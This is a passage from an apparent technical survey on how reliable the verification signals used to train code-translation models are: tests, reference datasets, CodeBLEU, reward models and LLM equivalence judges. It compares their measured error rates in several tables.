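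DSTC tries to limit the damage from wrong tests. The model writes several programs and several tests for each task, and every program runs against every test. The preferred example combines the program that passes the most tests with the hardest test it passes, the one the fewest programs pass. The rejected example combines an easy test with a weak program that fails it. Each example includes both the program and the test, so "passes" or "fails" correctly labels the combination even if the test is wrong. Training on these pairs with DPO improved StarCoder2's accuracy on several benchmarks.

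Choosing programs by the number of tests they pass is still a vote. If most of the programs and tests share one misunderstanding, the wrong program gets chosen. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) cite Ma and colleagues (2025), who found that generating more tests improved results, but warn that such circular agreement between programs and tests often produces faulty tests. Translation systems can avoid the vote by running the source program.

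### Correct translations that fail

Tests can also reject a correct translation. Rabbi and colleagues ran 6,164 translations between five languages and inspected 150 of GPT-4o's roughly 600 failures. Some programs failed because the compile command omitted a library they needed, such as C's mathematics library. Others ran out of time because the limit had been set for a faster language. When language models converted EvalPlus tests from Python to Java, they introduced errors in about 5–10% of the 164 tasks. Naming the target data types in the prompt reduced the error rate to below 1%.

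Rabbi and colleagues don't report how many of the 150 failures were false, so their study shows the kinds of error more clearly than their frequency. In training, the pattern of the errors may matter more than their number. Random errors partly cancel out, but if the mathematics library is missing, every correct C program that takes a square root is penalised, and the policy learns to avoid the function. The apparent problem with NicheCodeTranslator's Ruby labels would also be a systematic error.

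### Faults in AVATAR and CodeScope

Reference translations come from datasets that contain mistakes. When Jana and colleagues prepared CoTran's training data from AVATAR, a collection of Java and Python solutions to programming problems, they found pairs that did not compile or failed the tests on the original websites. They repaired minor faults by hand and discarded pairs with major ones, but give no count of either. Rabbi and colleagues later found four cases in AVATAR where the tests were wrong.

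Yuki and colleagues ran CodeScope's reference solutions on all the input-output pairs for each task and removed 65 of 5,382 tasks (1.2%) because at least one pair was inconsistent. This check does not show whether the program or the expected output is wrong. CodeScope's official code would have missed many of these problems because it tests each translation on only one pair, whereas Yuki and colleagues required translations to pass all pairs.

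Expected outputs can also disagree with the source program. AdaTrans repairs its translations by comparing them with recorded answers to contest problems. Hassnain found that for 7 of 100 problems, the C source program doesn't produce the recorded answers. Three of AdaTrans's nine defective translations follow the recorded answers instead of the C program. They may be better programs, but they count as wrong translations because they aren't functionally equivalent to the source.

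### CodeBLEU and test results

A faultless reference still leaves the problem of measuring similarity to it. Jana and colleagues report both CodeBLEU and the percentage of translations that passed all tests for CoTran and its competitors. These examples show how far the two can diverge:

| System | Direction | Correct | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Java to Python | 76.06% | 52.11 |
| CodeT5 after SFT | Java to Python | 40.95% | 55.34 |
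| CodeGPT | Java to Python | 24.86% | 38.38 |
| TSS, a rule-based converter | Java to Python | 0.46% | 41.87 |
| CoTran after SFT | Python to Java | 40.41% | 59.11 |
| CoTran, full system | Python to Java | 48.68% | 58.38 |

GPT-3.5 translated almost twice as many programs correctly as CodeT5 but had a lower CodeBLEU score, probably because it had not trained on this dataset and did not write in the style of the reference translations. CoTran's reinforcement learning raised the correctness of Python-to-Java translations by more than eight points, while CodeBLEU fell slightly.

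Across all systems, counting only the final version of CoTran, the two measures correlate at 0.71 for Java to Python and 0.90 for Python to Java. Much of this correlation comes from the gap between systems that hardly work and systems that often do. The correlation is far weaker for individual programs, as Näumann and colleagues found for text similarity and Naik found for CodeBERTScore-type scores.

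### Reward models on Themis-CodeRewardBench

A benchmark of reward models presents pairs of programs and counts how often the model gives the better one a higher score. Guessing gets 50%. Themis-CodeRewardBench, which Paul and colleagues built, has about 8,900 pairs in eight languages: C, C++, C#, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. It covers speed, memory use, readability and security as well as correctness. The correctness pairs include contest solutions before and after a bug fix, and fixes from real projects on GitHub. The table gives accuracy on these pairs for some of the models:

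| Reward model | Parameters | Accuracy on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM | 32 billion | 94.3% |
| Themis-RM | 8 billion | 91.8% |
| CodeScaler | 8 billion | 87.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 8 billion | 87.3% |
| AceCodeRM | 7 billion | 82.5% |
| AceCodeRM | 32 billion | 73.7% |
| R3 | 14 billion | 56.8% |

Paul and colleagues trained Themis-RM partly on data from the same kinds of source as the benchmark, which gives it an advantage, although the data came from different GitHub projects. R3 writes out its reasoning and then a score. Paul and colleagues found that models of this type often do badly because their written scores are too coarse to separate similar programs.

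If one of four candidates in a GRPO group is correct, a reward model with 87% accuracy and independent errors would rank that candidate first only about two-thirds of the time. Most of the models also did much worse on fixes from real projects than on contest code, and could hardly tell a nearly correct program from a less correct one. NicheCodeTranslator depends on telling such programs apart whenever all its candidates are wrong.

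Benchmark accuracy also does not reliably predict how useful a reward model is in training. Skywork and CodeScaler have almost the same accuracy in the table, and Skywork scores well above AceCodeRM. But in the CodeScaler experiments, training with CodeScaler produced by far the best policy and training with Skywork produced the worst. The two studies may have used different versions of the models, but Shum and colleagues saw the same thing with two reward models for bug fixing.

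The benchmark's prompts use words to describe a task or a change, but a reward model for translation has to compare a candidate with a source program. Equivalence-checking benchmarks are closer to this comparison task.

### Language models as judges of equivalence

Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, asked nine language models whether two programs do the same thing. Their dataset, PolyHuman, contains solutions that people submitted to programming contests in C++, Java and Python. Two accepted solutions to the same problem count as equivalent, and an accepted and a rejected one count as non-equivalent. The table shows the percentage of pairs that four of the models judged correctly when both programs were in the same language:

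| Model | Equivalent: C++ | Java | Python | Non-equivalent: C++ | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 83 | 84 | 80 | 83 | 89 | 93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59 | 62 | 66 | 91 | 94 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60 | 56 | 50 | 65 | 66 | 71 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Mistral answered "equivalent" almost every time, so its overall accuracy of about 50% does not measure its understanding of code. Used as a reward, it would approve nearly any translation. The best model, o4-mini, wrongly accepted 17% of the non-equivalent pairs in C++, 11% in Java and 7% in Python. It accepted more of them on harder problems, and its answers often changed when the researchers repeated a question.

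Some of these apparent mistakes may be correct answers. The contest websites also reject programs that are too slow or use too much memory, and PolyHuman counts these as non-equivalent even if they would eventually print the right output.

False acceptances do the most damage when correct translations are rare. Suppose a judge accepts 83% of correct translations and 17% of wrong ones, as o4-mini does in C++. If half the candidates are correct, 83% of those it accepts are correct. If one candidate in ten is correct, only 35% of those it accepts are. A learned judge is therefore least trustworthy for rare languages, where it would also be most convenient.

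Comparing programs in different languages seems to be even harder. In *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025), models judged pairs of Java and Python programs less accurately than pairs written in the same language. Altering the Python program without changing its behaviour lowered their accuracy further.

*EquiBench* (2025) adds languages closer to the hardware. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of 17 models, was right on 83–88% of Python pairs, 84.5% of x86-64 assembly pairs, 68.8% of C pairs and 59.0% of CUDA pairs. It recognised only 27.5% of the equivalent CUDA pairs as equivalent, where one program was a heavily optimised version of the other. The non-equivalent CUDA pairs were easier because they came from unrelated programs. When the researchers removed a single synchronisation command from a correct CUDA program, o3-mini still called the two versions equivalent.

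Much stronger models have appeared since o3-mini and o4-mini, so the best current judges probably have lower error rates. The rates reported here are more relevant to training runs that use a small, cheap model to score hundreds of thousands of candidates.

### Measured error rates

The rates below come from different tasks and materials, so they do not rank the signals against one another.

| Signal | Type of error | Measured rate | Source |
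|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Accepts wrong translations | Compilation rate of up to 100% with none correct, for one program | Ludwig and colleagues |
| Supplied tests | Pass a translation that fails new tests | 6 of 6 interpreters, which failed 8–38% of the new tests | *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* |
| Built-in checks of C-to-Rust systems | Accept a defective translation | 86 of 126 defective translations | Hassnain |
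| Human-written test suites | Miss a planted fault | 44% of faults in C++ projects | Pasternak and colleagues |
| Tests converted by a language model | Reject correct translations | Conversion errors in about 5–10% of tasks | Rabbi and colleagues |
| A model's own tests | Leave wrong answers in training data | 52% of answers, as judged by a larger model | Liu and colleagues |
| References and expected outputs | Contradict each other | 65 of 5,382 tasks (1.2%) | Yuki and colleagues |
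| CodeBLEU | Ranks a less accurate system higher | CodeT5 (41% correct) above GPT-3.5 (76% correct) | Jana and colleagues |
| Reward models | Prefer the worse program | 6% of pairs for the best model, 13% for CodeScaler 8B | Paul and colleagues |
| Language model as judge (o4-mini) | Accepts non-equivalent programs | 17% in C++, 11% in Java, 7% in Python | Sun and colleagues |
| Language model as judge (o4-mini) | Rejects equivalent programs | 17% in C++, 16% in Java, 20% in Python | Sun and colleagues |
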